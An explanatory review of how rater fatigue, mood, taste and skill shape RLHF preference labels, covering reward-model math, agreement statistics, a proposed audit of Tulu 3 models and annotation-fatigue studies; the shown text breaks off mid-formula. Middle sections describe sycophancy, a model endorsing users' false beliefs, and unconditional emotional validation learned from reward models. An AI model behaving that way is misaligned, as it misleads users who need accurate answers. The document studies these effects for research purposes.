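# Rater State and Rater Disagreement in RLHF Preference Data: What the Methods Measure and What They Miss

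## What a preference label records

Developers first train large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that writes fluently but is not yet a good assistant. It may answer a question and then add unrelated facts. Developers therefore train the model further, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer.

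Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, are the people who judge a model's responses. Each judgement they record is a preference label, either that one response is better than another or that a response scores, say, 80 out of 100. Suppose a user writes that her father died last week and that she cannot sleep. The model drafts two replies, one warm and sympathetic, the other cooler and with practical advice about sleep. If a rater picks the warmer reply, the dataset records that choice but not the reason for it.

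### From a label to a trained model

A widely used breakdown of RLHF has three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model, and optimise the language model against it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) follows this breakdown in its survey of RLHF's weaknesses.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a contractor ranked between four and nine responses for each prompt. Four responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so one person's ranking for one prompt can add 36 comparisons to the data. These comparisons are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples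 too closely to predict new ones well. The researchers switched to processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

The second step produces the reward model. Developers take a language model, remove its final layer and train it to output a single number for each response, a score for how good the response is. Nobody ever observes the true score, so it has to come out of the comparisons. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

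P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. If the warm reply is one point ahead, a rater who picks it adds a penalty of 0.31, and a rater who picks the cooler one adds 1.31. The second label also pushes the score gap about 2.7 times as hard, because less probable labels push harder, whatever the reason for them.

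Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons can identify differences in score but not absolute levels, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In the third step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, because training without a penalty will favor responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model's scores replaced the raters' judgments.

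*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) compared the gaps between reward model scores with the choices people made. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels closely matched the formula that converts a score gap into a probability of preference, while those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident. The scores can therefore predict what similar raters will choose, but they don't show the reasons for those choices.

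Human raters do a smaller share of preference labeling than they did in 2022, and AI models now do much of it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Academic experiments find that AI labels work about as well as human ones. Yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they do not disclose their mix of human and AI labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and that AI labels are the reverse. The rule holds for human labels only if whatever raters add to them averages out. The effects of fatigue at random hours might average out, but a taste that most of the raters share will not.

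### State, disposition and capacity

The Bradley–Terry formula, as developers normally use it, has no term for the rater. If 73 of 100 labels favour the warm reply, the fitted gap between the two replies' scores is about 1. The gap is the same whether 73 raters would always choose warmth and 27 never would, or all 100 would each choose it 73% of the time.

The single rater's choice between the two replies to the grieving user could have several explanations. Perhaps the rater was exhausted at the end of a long shift, skimmed both replies and took the one that sounded kind. That is an effect of **rater state**, a temporary condition such as mood, fatigue, stress or attention. Perhaps the rater likes warmth in any reply. That is a **rater disposition**, a lasting feature that is not an ability. Dispositions include tastes, values and habits of using a scale, such as severity, the tendency to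 score everything lower (or as more harmful) than other people do. Or perhaps the rater has spent years with bereaved people and can tell which reply will help this user. That is **rater capacity**, a lasting ability that improves judgement across items and occasions.

A single choice is consistent with all three explanations, and only the rater's choices in other situations could distinguish them. An exhausted rater might choose differently after a night's sleep. A rater who prefers warmth will choose the warm reply again tomorrow, and will also choose it for a user who only wants to know a tax deadline. A rater who knows what helps will choose the warm reply for the grieving user and the plain one for the user with the tax question, and will reject a warm reply that recommends a dangerous dose of sleeping pills.

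Finding a state effect therefore requires measurements at different times, and finding a disposition requires many items. Measuring capacity also requires an external criterion, which is a standard independent of the raters' own agreement, such as a checkable fact or a later outcome. The pills example has one, but it is much harder to check whether warmth was the better choice for the mourner.

Casper and colleagues do not use these three terms, but their list of problems with human feedback divides in much the same way. They separate mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care from raters' biases and opinions, and both from tasks that people cannot judge well. They call the first two tractable and the last a fundamental limit of RLHF. The separation matters because time pressure does not explain every missed error. In one result they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed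 more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Rater state, expertise and taste overlap. Exhaustion can temporarily reduce a rater's skill, and a long career can give a rater both expertise and a taste for how things should sound.

### How often raters agree

The usual check on preference labels is inter-rater agreement, or how often different raters give the same label to the same item. (How often one rater repeats a label on a second occasion, test–retest agreement, is a separate measurement.) Raw percentages flatter the raters, since people who guess also agree some of the time: half the time with two options, a quarter of the time with four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

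kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with many raters and missing labels, and on a numerical scale it can count 70 against 75 as a smaller disagreement than 10 against 90.

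The early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic report raw agreement percentages. Raters picked the best of four texts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and the better of two summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). To make the figures roughly comparable, the last column below applies the kappa formula, with chance agreement set at one in four for four-way choices and one in two for pairs.

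| Paper | Who agreed with whom | Options | Raw agreement | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Rater with rater | 4 | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) | 0.17, 0.28 |
| | Author with author | 4 | 62% (sentiment), 61% (summaries) | 0.49, 0.48 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Rater with rater | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Rater with researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
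| | Researcher with researcher | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training rater with training rater | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Held-out rater with held-out rater | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researcher with crowdworker | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |

Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 72.6% measure different kinds of agreement, though they often appear together. Anthropic's figure is more comparable to the 77% agreement between raters and researchers in the 2020 summarisation work, although the tasks differed. Agreement also varies widely with difficulty. In the 2020 work, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. When they had discussed the cases, they agreed about 95% of the time.

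Agreement is also a poor guide to capacity. In the 2019 summary task, raters agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the study's authors (38%). Either a shared skill or a shared shortcut could produce that pattern. A skilled rater may also have the lowest agreement in a group, as a bereavement counsellor might among nine people who like warm prose.

### Ordinary quality controls

Developers often screen annotators with a test. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, the researchers gave 50 candidates ten pairs of responses with an easily recognisable winner, required at least nine correct answers, and recruited 16 people. Such a test keeps out careless or badly confused annotators but does little to produce agreement on hard cases. On the benchmark itself, human agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% depending on the type of task.

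OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT was more demanding. Candidates ranked responses and flagged sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded. A candidate could pass the agreement tests by judging well or by sharing the researchers' tastes. The held-out raters in the table, who never took the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more than the screened group did. This doesn't suggest that screening improved agreement, but it is weak evidence because agreement depends so much on the items being rated.

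Anthropic used a different sign of ability. It spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing because it conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers better. Nobody tested this conjecture against an external criterion. The raters often preferred responses containing broken web links, an error they could have found with one click. The labels do not record whether they lacked the skill, the time or the inclination to check.

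Raters take an entry test only once, but their work can be checked throughout using items with known answers. For OpenAI's 2019 experiments, the data company Scale AI mixed such items in with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This can catch a rater whose work deteriorates. But the "known" answers were mostly ones that several trusted raters had agreed on, so raters were still being compared with a consensus. Attention checks are cruder. An item might include an instruction to choose the left-hand response, which catches someone who has stopped reading but not a tired rater who still reads the instructions.

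In the 2020 summarisation work, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had matched the researchers independently 72% of the time on every item, the vote should have reached about 81%. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same items, and a majority vote can't remove an error or a taste that the raters share. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Dropping the raters with the lowest agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

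The same team checked for drift by including one standard type of comparison in most batches. The raters' preference stayed about constant, which suggests that the group was stable over months, but this check would not reveal a few hours of poor judgment by one rater.

### Two datasets that keep track of the rater

Most preference datasets say almost nothing about who gave each label. Two exceptions come up repeatedly in research on rater differences.

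*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links 1,500 participants from 75 countries to 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI. They then wrote their own opening prompts, many of them on values or controversial subjects, and saw up to four responses from different models. They scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The top-scoring model continued the conversation, and participants then scored two of its responses at each turn. Because one person scored the competing responses together, a habit of marking everything 15 points low disappears when a researcher converts the scores to rankings. The rankings still reflect a participant's taste for warmth, as well as any passing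 mood that makes warm replies look better. Kirk and colleagues caution that slider scores are noisier within a person and harder to compare between people than rankings are. Because participants chose their own topics, two of them seldom judged the same responses.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 raters in the United States score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. The raters judged possible user requests rather than model replies. The researchers chose many borderline prompts because they treat disagreement as information about people's values, a view called perspectivism, and do not want to average it away. Because every rater scored every prompt, a severe rater is easy to spot. Questionnaires also recorded each rater's values, moral outlook, empathy and familiarity with AI. But each person scored each prompt only once, so a severe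 rater and a rater having a bad day can look alike, and none of the questionnaires tests how well a rater recognises harm.

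## Theory and simulation: how a rater's state could enter a trained model

A bad month shared by a fifth of the raters might affect a dataset of 100,000 labels, even though one rater's bad day hardly matters. This concern motivates a rater-state audit proposed in 2026. Its designers suggest that people who label under sustained strain, for instance after weeks of prompts about abuse and self-harm, start to prefer replies that comfort the user. Models trained on their labels would then learn to comfort in the same way. The designers argue that this could happen and propose a way to check for it, but they have no direct evidence that it has happened to any model.

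They call the change in a rater's preferences *rater state shift*. The *rater state confound* is the effect of this shift on the recorded labels, which seem to be only about the two replies but also partly reflect the person comparing them. *Rater state bias* is what remains of that effect after developers pool the labels and train a reward model on them. The bias is *correlated* when raters who share an employer, a schedule or a run of disturbing material shift together.

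A rater might carry over strain from safety labelling, in which case their preferences should change some time after their assignment changes. Or the comparisons themselves might be disturbing, in which case preferences should drift within a session as the rater sees more distressing prompts. Most of the evidence that such work is stressful comes from content moderators, with little from preference raters.

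### From a shifted rater to a shifted model

Take one pair of replies, and let p0 be the probability that raters in their ordinary condition prefer reply A to reply B. Strain adds δ to that probability, and raters give a fraction f of all labels under strain. The pooled preference is then

(1 − f) × p0 + f × (p0 + δ) = p0 + fδ

The designers answer the objection that a few distressed people would have little effect on a large dataset by pointing out that the result does not depend on the number of raters. Hiring ten times as many raters brings the measured preference closer to p0 + fδ. It moves the measurement closer to p0 only if the new raters reduce f, the share of labels given under strain.

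In the worked example, raters give 20% of the labels under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing A by 0.15. This raises the overall probability of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.53 (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits this pair exactly must score A higher than B by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge that gap. Training penalizes drift from the starting model, with strength λ. The ideal trained model multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. An extra 0.12 of reward therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3, and two replies that started out equally likely now split 77–23. If λ is 1, the factor is only 1.13, and the model reproduces the raters' 53–47 split.

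All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured f or δ among preference raters, and real training only approximates the ideal solution.

The factor of 3.3 also looks less dramatic because optimisation enlarges other differences too. Suppose B is plainly better, so that only 27% of ordinary labels favour A, and strain raises that to 30%. With λ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the odds against A fall from about 21,000:1 to about 4,800:1, and users will almost never see A in either case. A shared mood would change a model's behaviour mainly on questions where ordinary opinion is close to evenly divided, as it may well be on how warmly to answer a grieving user.

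The argument also requires strain to push raters in the same direction. If it drew half of the affected raters towards comforting replies and drove the other half away by as much, δ would average zero. Tiredness may have no direction. A rater too tired to read will pick A half the time. If 20% of labels are such guesses, a true preference of 73% shows up as 68%, and the reward model learns the same preference more weakly, with a reward gap of 0.77 instead of about 1.

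### Why shared conditions hide the bias

Correlation between raters sounds as if it should make the bias bigger. In this model it doesn't: the average shift stays at fδ. Correlation reduces the amount of independent information in the labels, which survey statisticians express as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster, such as a team at one contractor, and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same cluster. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are only as informative as about 48 independent raters (1,000 / 20.9). At a correlation of 0.2, they are only as informative as about 25. The designers chose these correlations for illustration, and no one has measured the real figure for preference raters.

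Adding raters to the same teams would barely help. Doubling every team to 400 raises the effective number of independent votes from 48 to 49. On an evenly split question, 48 independent votes have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 3-point shift would be indistinguishable from noise. With 1,000 independent votes, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

Recording the raters' condition would help much more. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing strained labels with ordinary ones (0.65 against 0.50) takes about 170 labels of each kind. If nobody recorded which labels were strained, the auditor can only compare a pool in which a fifth of the labels are strained with a pool in which none are (0.53 against 0.50), and that takes about 4,300 labels from each pool. Both figures assume independent labels, so clustered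 data would require many more.

### When optimisation enlarges a bias

The audit takes its account of amplification from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when a bias among raters makes a trained model more sycophantic than the model it started from. Under light optimisation, this happens when the reward model scores agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones.

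Whether the reward model favours agreement depends on the comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. In each of these, the raters' preference can be expressed as the log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly, the reward model favours agreement if and only if the average of these log-odds is above zero.

Average log-odds can favour one kind of reply when most votes favour another. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The agreeing reply wins nine of the ten comparisons and 54% of the votes, yet its average log-odds is slightly negative because the strong rejection in the tenth comparison outweighs the mild preference in the others. Strained raters could likewise prefer comforting replies in most comparisons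 and still produce a reward model that scores those replies lower on average.

Real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that even then, the reward model will favour agreement if the average log-odds exceeds a margin that grows with the model's average error. A small error can make this margin too large for a small bias to exceed. If the relevant probabilities all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, an average error of 1.1 percentage points raises the margin to about 0.12, which is the average log-odds in the audit's example. The reward model might still favour agreement, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

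The effect also depends on how often the starting model gushes. Multiplying the odds of a behaviour by 3.3 raises its frequency from 50% of replies to 77%, but from 1% to only about 3%, so a small tilt in the reward will not make a model start gushing if it hardly ever did before.

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behaviour on factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the others.

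This is good evidence that a tilted reward changes behaviour in the direction of the tilt. The theory behind it assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and the researchers did not trace the tilt to particular raters. They suggest that raters may like supportive answers, or answers that match their own beliefs. Both would be dispositions that raters have even when rested.

### The signature in the model's replies

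The audit's designers expect strained raters to reward a style they call *survival level emotional authenticity*. A reply in this style immediately acknowledges the user's feelings, validates them unconditionally, and mirrors the emotion, staying with it for a while before turning to anything practical. For the user whose father has died, such a reply might first affirm her pain and discuss sleep only at the end. The designers make five predictions and plan a pilot study that can examine some of them.

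| Prediction | What the pilot can do with it |
|---|---|
| The more distressing material raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Nothing: this needs companies' private records of individual raters |
| The style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Test it within each model |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Nothing: the pilot's models have no documented difference of this kind |
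| Affected models validate more and redirect less when a user is in distress | Compare the models, without linking any difference to raters' conditions |
| On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a stock refusal | Compare the models, again without that link |

The rival explanation in these tests is ordinary training for a warm, agreeable tone. The designers assume this training would raise warmth about equally on every kind of prompt.

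Software measures the style by counting hedges, clinical language and validating phrases that have no "if", "but" or "however" nearby. A classifier labels each sentence as validation, question or redirection, where redirection means offering coping strategies, resources or solutions. A key measure is the validation-to-redirection ratio, (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V and R are the numbers of validation and redirection sentences. A reply with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, and a reply with two of each scores 1. Other measures record how early validation begins and how closely the emotional words in the reply match those in the prompt.

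The full protocol uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma or grief, 50 about loneliness or lost relationships, 50 neutral requests and 50 on the border between emotional support and safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. The designers compare the answers to the emotional prompts with replies that people wrote in online support groups. They recognise that these groups tend to validate everything, which could hide excessive validation by the models, and recommend a second baseline closer to clinical practice.

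### A pilot on three stages of one model

The pilot will use three copies of Tulu 3, a family of openly available language models whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. All three descend from the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The first was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The second then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The third went through both stages, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each copy will answer 200 prompts five times, giving 3,000 responses in total.

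The analysis has three phases. The designers first check the measurements on a fifth of the responses and drop any measure that agrees too poorly with reference labels (a kappa of 0.6 or less for categories). They also resample the models to see whether the scores repeat, which resembles a test–retest check but tests the model's consistency rather than a rater's. Next, they test whether the measures rise and fall together as the theory predicts. Finally, they combine most of the measures into one score and test whether it is higher on distress prompts than on neutral ones, and whether that difference changes by more than 0.3 standard deviations between training stages.

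The designers have published a plan for the pilot but no results. They say the pilot is a test of the instrument and cannot show whether rater state caused anything.

### What the audit could and could not detect

A positive result would show that preference tuning changed how a model responds to distress, which many things besides strained raters could cause. A null result would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis because, as the designers point out, it would apply only to these versions of one model.

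The most obvious alternative explanation is deliberate design. A company might want its model to acknowledge a bereaved user's feelings first and to answer a tax question plainly, and might instruct its raters accordingly. The model would then be warmer mainly on distress prompts, as the audit predicts. The comparison with uniform warmth rules out only training that makes a model equally warm on every prompt, which few developers would choose. The audit's designers reply that company policy and rater state can both contribute, and that the open question is whether rater state adds a distinguishable effect. That is fair, but the pilot's measurements cannot distinguish it, and the designers accept that only data on raters or controlled experiments could.

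Some of the predicted coherence also comes from how the measures are defined. The validation-to-redirection and validation-to-question ratios share a numerator, so they will tend to rise together in any validating text. A reply that opens with an acknowledgement will usually score as both acknowledging and early. Several measures also depend on the same sentence classifier, and the designers warn that its mistakes could affect them all at once.

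It is harder to decide what counts as an error. In the equation, p0 is the preference of unstrained raters, which is not necessarily the better one. A rater who has spent a month reading about grief may have become worse at judging replies to the bereaved, or may have learned what helps. Either change would produce a positive δ. The designers suggest clinical practice or considered reflection as possible standards, but the audit does not score replies by whether they help anyone. Without such an external standard, auditors could mistake a lasting improvement in a rater's judgment for a temporary state.

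The designers make a strong point that the usual check on reward models can miss the effect of rater strain. Developers usually test whether the model predicts held-out labels, which normally come from the same pool of raters. If strain has shaped both the training labels and the held-out labels, a reward model that has absorbed the effect will pass.

Preference records with times and rater identities would test the hypothesis much better than model text would. The designers propose looking for drift within sessions, for raters whose preferences change at the same time, and for sudden changes around new instructions or surges of sensitive prompts. They say that stable preferences, after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, would weaken their hypothesis. They also suggest experiments, subject to ethical review, that compare neutral with induced stress, or raters with and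 without training in emotional regulation. Random assignment would rule out deliberate design as the explanation for a difference between groups, because both would receive the same instructions from the company.

### When the rater is another model

No human gave the pilot's new preference labels. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers then paired the top-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which simplifies this recipe, puts the cost of ratings on 271,000 prompts at about $10,000. GPT-4o does not get tired, so any effect of human strain would have to be indirect.

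This is a second intended use of the pilot. Users have singled out GPT-4o for its emotional tone. If the model has the predicted style and favours it when judging other models, tuning on its labels could pass the style to a model that was never trained on the original human raters' labels. The equation for strained raters also applies here. When a single judge gives every label, f is 1 and the judge's bias is undiluted, so a tilt of 0.03 in GPT-4o would have the same effect as the strained fifth of the workforce in the earlier example.

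GPT-4o also wrote some of the example answers in Tulu 3's first training stage, so the pilot's baseline may already have the style. The designers will therefore look for an increase after preference tuning. An increase would suggest that the style can pass through labels, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-4o got it from strained raters, OpenAI's intentions or something else. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests more cleanly whether a trait can pass through labels. A judge model biased towards a particular animal ranks number sequences from a neutral model, and the researchers then train the neutral model on those rankings. Any bias it acquires must come through the labels, not the meaning of the text.

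### Simulated raters

*It's Up to Interpretation* (ICML 2026) used language models as annotators in different affective states. The states produced different preferences, but pooling the labels hid these differences, and standard measures of inter-rater agreement could not distinguish them from random noise.

The share of labels favouring a reply and the rate at which raters agree can be the same whether or not raters' states affect their choices. Suppose calm raters choose the warm reply 40% of the time and distressed raters choose it 80% of the time, with equal numbers of each. Overall, 60% of labels favour the warm reply, and two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time. If there were no states and every rater had a 60% chance of choosing the warm reply, both figures would be the same.

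Shared states can even raise the agreement rate. If both raters of an item are always in the same state because they work the same shift, they agree 60% of the time. A manager who judged quality by agreement would then mistake the effect of shared distress for an improvement in quality.

This point about agreement is mathematical, so it holds whether the raters are people or models. The size and direction of the simulated effect may not hold for people. A language model told that it is distressed produces what its training has associated with distress, and a tired person at the end of a shift may behave differently.

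Models may not distinguish one state from another. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, asked three language models 127 questions, with either one of six psychological profiles of the user or no profile. Adding any profile changed the answers noticeably, but the differences between profiles were small and fell just short of statistical significance. A simulation that compares a "distressed" rater with an unprompted one could therefore be measuring the effect of having any persona, rather than the effect of distress. It also needs a comparison with other personas, such as a cheerful or a bored rater.

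The result can also depend on the choice of model. Harry and colleagues also had three reward models score identical responses for users with different profiles. When the user was anxious and vulnerable, one reward model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations and another's fell by 1.12. The profiles described users' states, not raters', and GPT-4o had inferred them from Reddit posts. Still, two simulations of a distressed rater could plausibly give δ opposite signs, and neither would establish how distressed people actually rate responses.

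The same paper reports that 72–74% of the psychological variation in people's posts is within a person and the rest is between people. This split should not be applied to raters, because the within-person share includes measurement error, which looks considerable. Two methods of scoring the same trait in the same posts had an average correlation of only 0.06. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration and notes that the two methods agree much better on the overall shape of a post's profile.

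Other simulations use no language model and instead assume how people behave. Mortágua (2025, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*) created three groups of 30 artificial annotators and asked whether software should consider mood and fatigue when assigning items to annotators. In active learning, a model picks the items whose labels would improve it most. The five datasets covered wine quality, breast cancer, survival on the Titanic, handwritten digits and clothing. All have recorded correct answers, which preference data usually lack.

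Each annotator had a baseline accuracy drawn from a distribution with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 7 points. Each point of mood, on a scale of 1 to 10, changed accuracy by 6%. Mortágua based this figure on studies of happiness and productivity in other kinds of work, and reduced their figures to be cautious. Fatigue began at 50 labels and rose one level with every 20 more. Mortágua found no data on how much each level should reduce accuracy, so tried both 2% and 4%.

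Software that used the annotators' mood and fatigue obtained 36.78% more correct labels than software that used only their past accuracy, or 42.34% more with the higher fatigue penalty. Part of the advantage probably came from spreading out the work, since a system that uses only past accuracy will keep choosing the same strong annotators as they tire. The accuracy of the models trained on the labels rose much less, by 2.49% and 3.65%. On the breast cancer data, where the model was already over 95% accurate, there was practically no gain.

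Mortágua acknowledges that the result is expected, because the software used the same factors that generated the errors. One point of mood matters almost as much as one standard deviation of lasting ability in this simulated workforce only because the program sets both numbers. The results can help a manager work out whether tracking fatigue would be worth the expense if each level of fatigue increased errors by a given amount. Measuring the actual increase requires observing real annotators, as Mortágua recommends.

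## What work records show about fatigue and drift

Labelling software usually stores who submitted each label and when. An analyst can use these records to see whether a rater sped up, slowed down or kept giving the same answer. The records don't measure tiredness, so the analyst has to infer it from behaviour that often has other explanations.

### What companies and researchers check

Scale, a data vendor to frontier laboratories, describes its quality checks in *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026). AI agents check each label against the project's rules, and human experts review edge cases. Other software estimates whether a chatbot wrote a rater's answer, filters out gibberish, and looks for "behavioral risk", meaning interaction patterns that suggest low effort or faked work. A separate model matches people to projects by background, skills and past work.

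These checks go beyond speed, agreement and items with known answers, but they are meant to catch cheating, carelessness and lack of skill, so an honest rater near the end of a long shift might pass them all. Scale does not say which patterns it counts as risky, and its description of the checks does not mention fatigue, mood or hours worked.

Anthropic's public statement on crowd workers concerns their welfare. It is a passage in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by ConductAtlas, which catalogues company policies. These workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and Anthropic's contracts with the platforms that engage them include "wellness standards". The passage does not specify the standards, so outsiders cannot tell whether platforms have to limit or record shifts.

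Researchers mostly check how long raters take. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends flagging unusually fast labels for review, because raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters each compared 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers plotted the time per pair to look for fatigue. The raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish a pair in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read two 450-word stories at 500 words a minute, with no time left to score them on six qualities. The researchers kept the fastest rater's data because this rater was a professional reader whose pace stayed steady, which is reasonable, although someone who is skimming can also keep a steady pace.

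### Three raters and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. All three were native speakers. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled seven batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label.

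Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. These figures are from a version of kappa that sets chance agreement by the number of available labels. The overall figure of 0.76 counts as "excellent" by convention but does not show the decline. Longer tweets were not much harder to agree on, and it made no difference whether Setswana was the language-detection software's first or second guess.

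The raters' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clearest for two of the raters, who also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on, when agreement also dropped. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling without much thought.

However, run length depends on the mix of labels as well as on attention. In the finished dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If tweets with that mix arrive in random order, a perfectly attentive rater will produce runs averaging 1.6 labels. With a mix of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average would be about 1.9. A few batches with many neutral tweets could therefore lengthen the runs even if raters stayed attentive. Shuffling each rater's labels within a batch and measuring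 the runs again would show how much of the increase comes from the mix.

Meanwhile, the raters' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Yet the times for agreed and disputed tweets were nearly identical. Speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most steeply after speed had levelled off. A check for faster work would therefore have flagged the second batch but not the fifth.

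This makes speed alone a poor sign of quality. Practice and carelessness both make people faster, and a tired person may slow down. The comparison is fairly imprecise, though, because it groups times by tweet. When one rater disagrees with the other two, only one of the three times is the dissenter's. A more precise test would compare the dissenter's time with that person's usual pace.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together the three raters had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets with more than a day between the first and last labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They also point to the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines, and the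 seventh, which ran into preparation for the end of the semester, had an average gap of over 20 days.

A delay between two people's labels cannot by itself change either label. Gaps in the first two batches averaged less than a day, so the closely timed tweets probably came mostly from the early weeks. If so, comparing them with the other tweets also captures everything else that changed over the ten weeks. Three people would also have to work in step to stay within a minute of one another for hundreds of tweets. The software hid their labels from one another, but its timestamps cannot show whether they sat together and talked.

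### A million answers about street scenes

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed about a million answers that 94 workers gave over six days. The workers answered questions about small sections of street photographs, such as whether the object shown was a human being, and took 0.9 seconds per answer on average. At least five people answered each question. Answers that differed from the majority or were "can't solve" counted as minority answers, and these made up 4.2% of the total.

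The researchers modelled the log-odds of a minority answer as

image effect + worker effect + β₁t + β₂t² + controls for the question and the day

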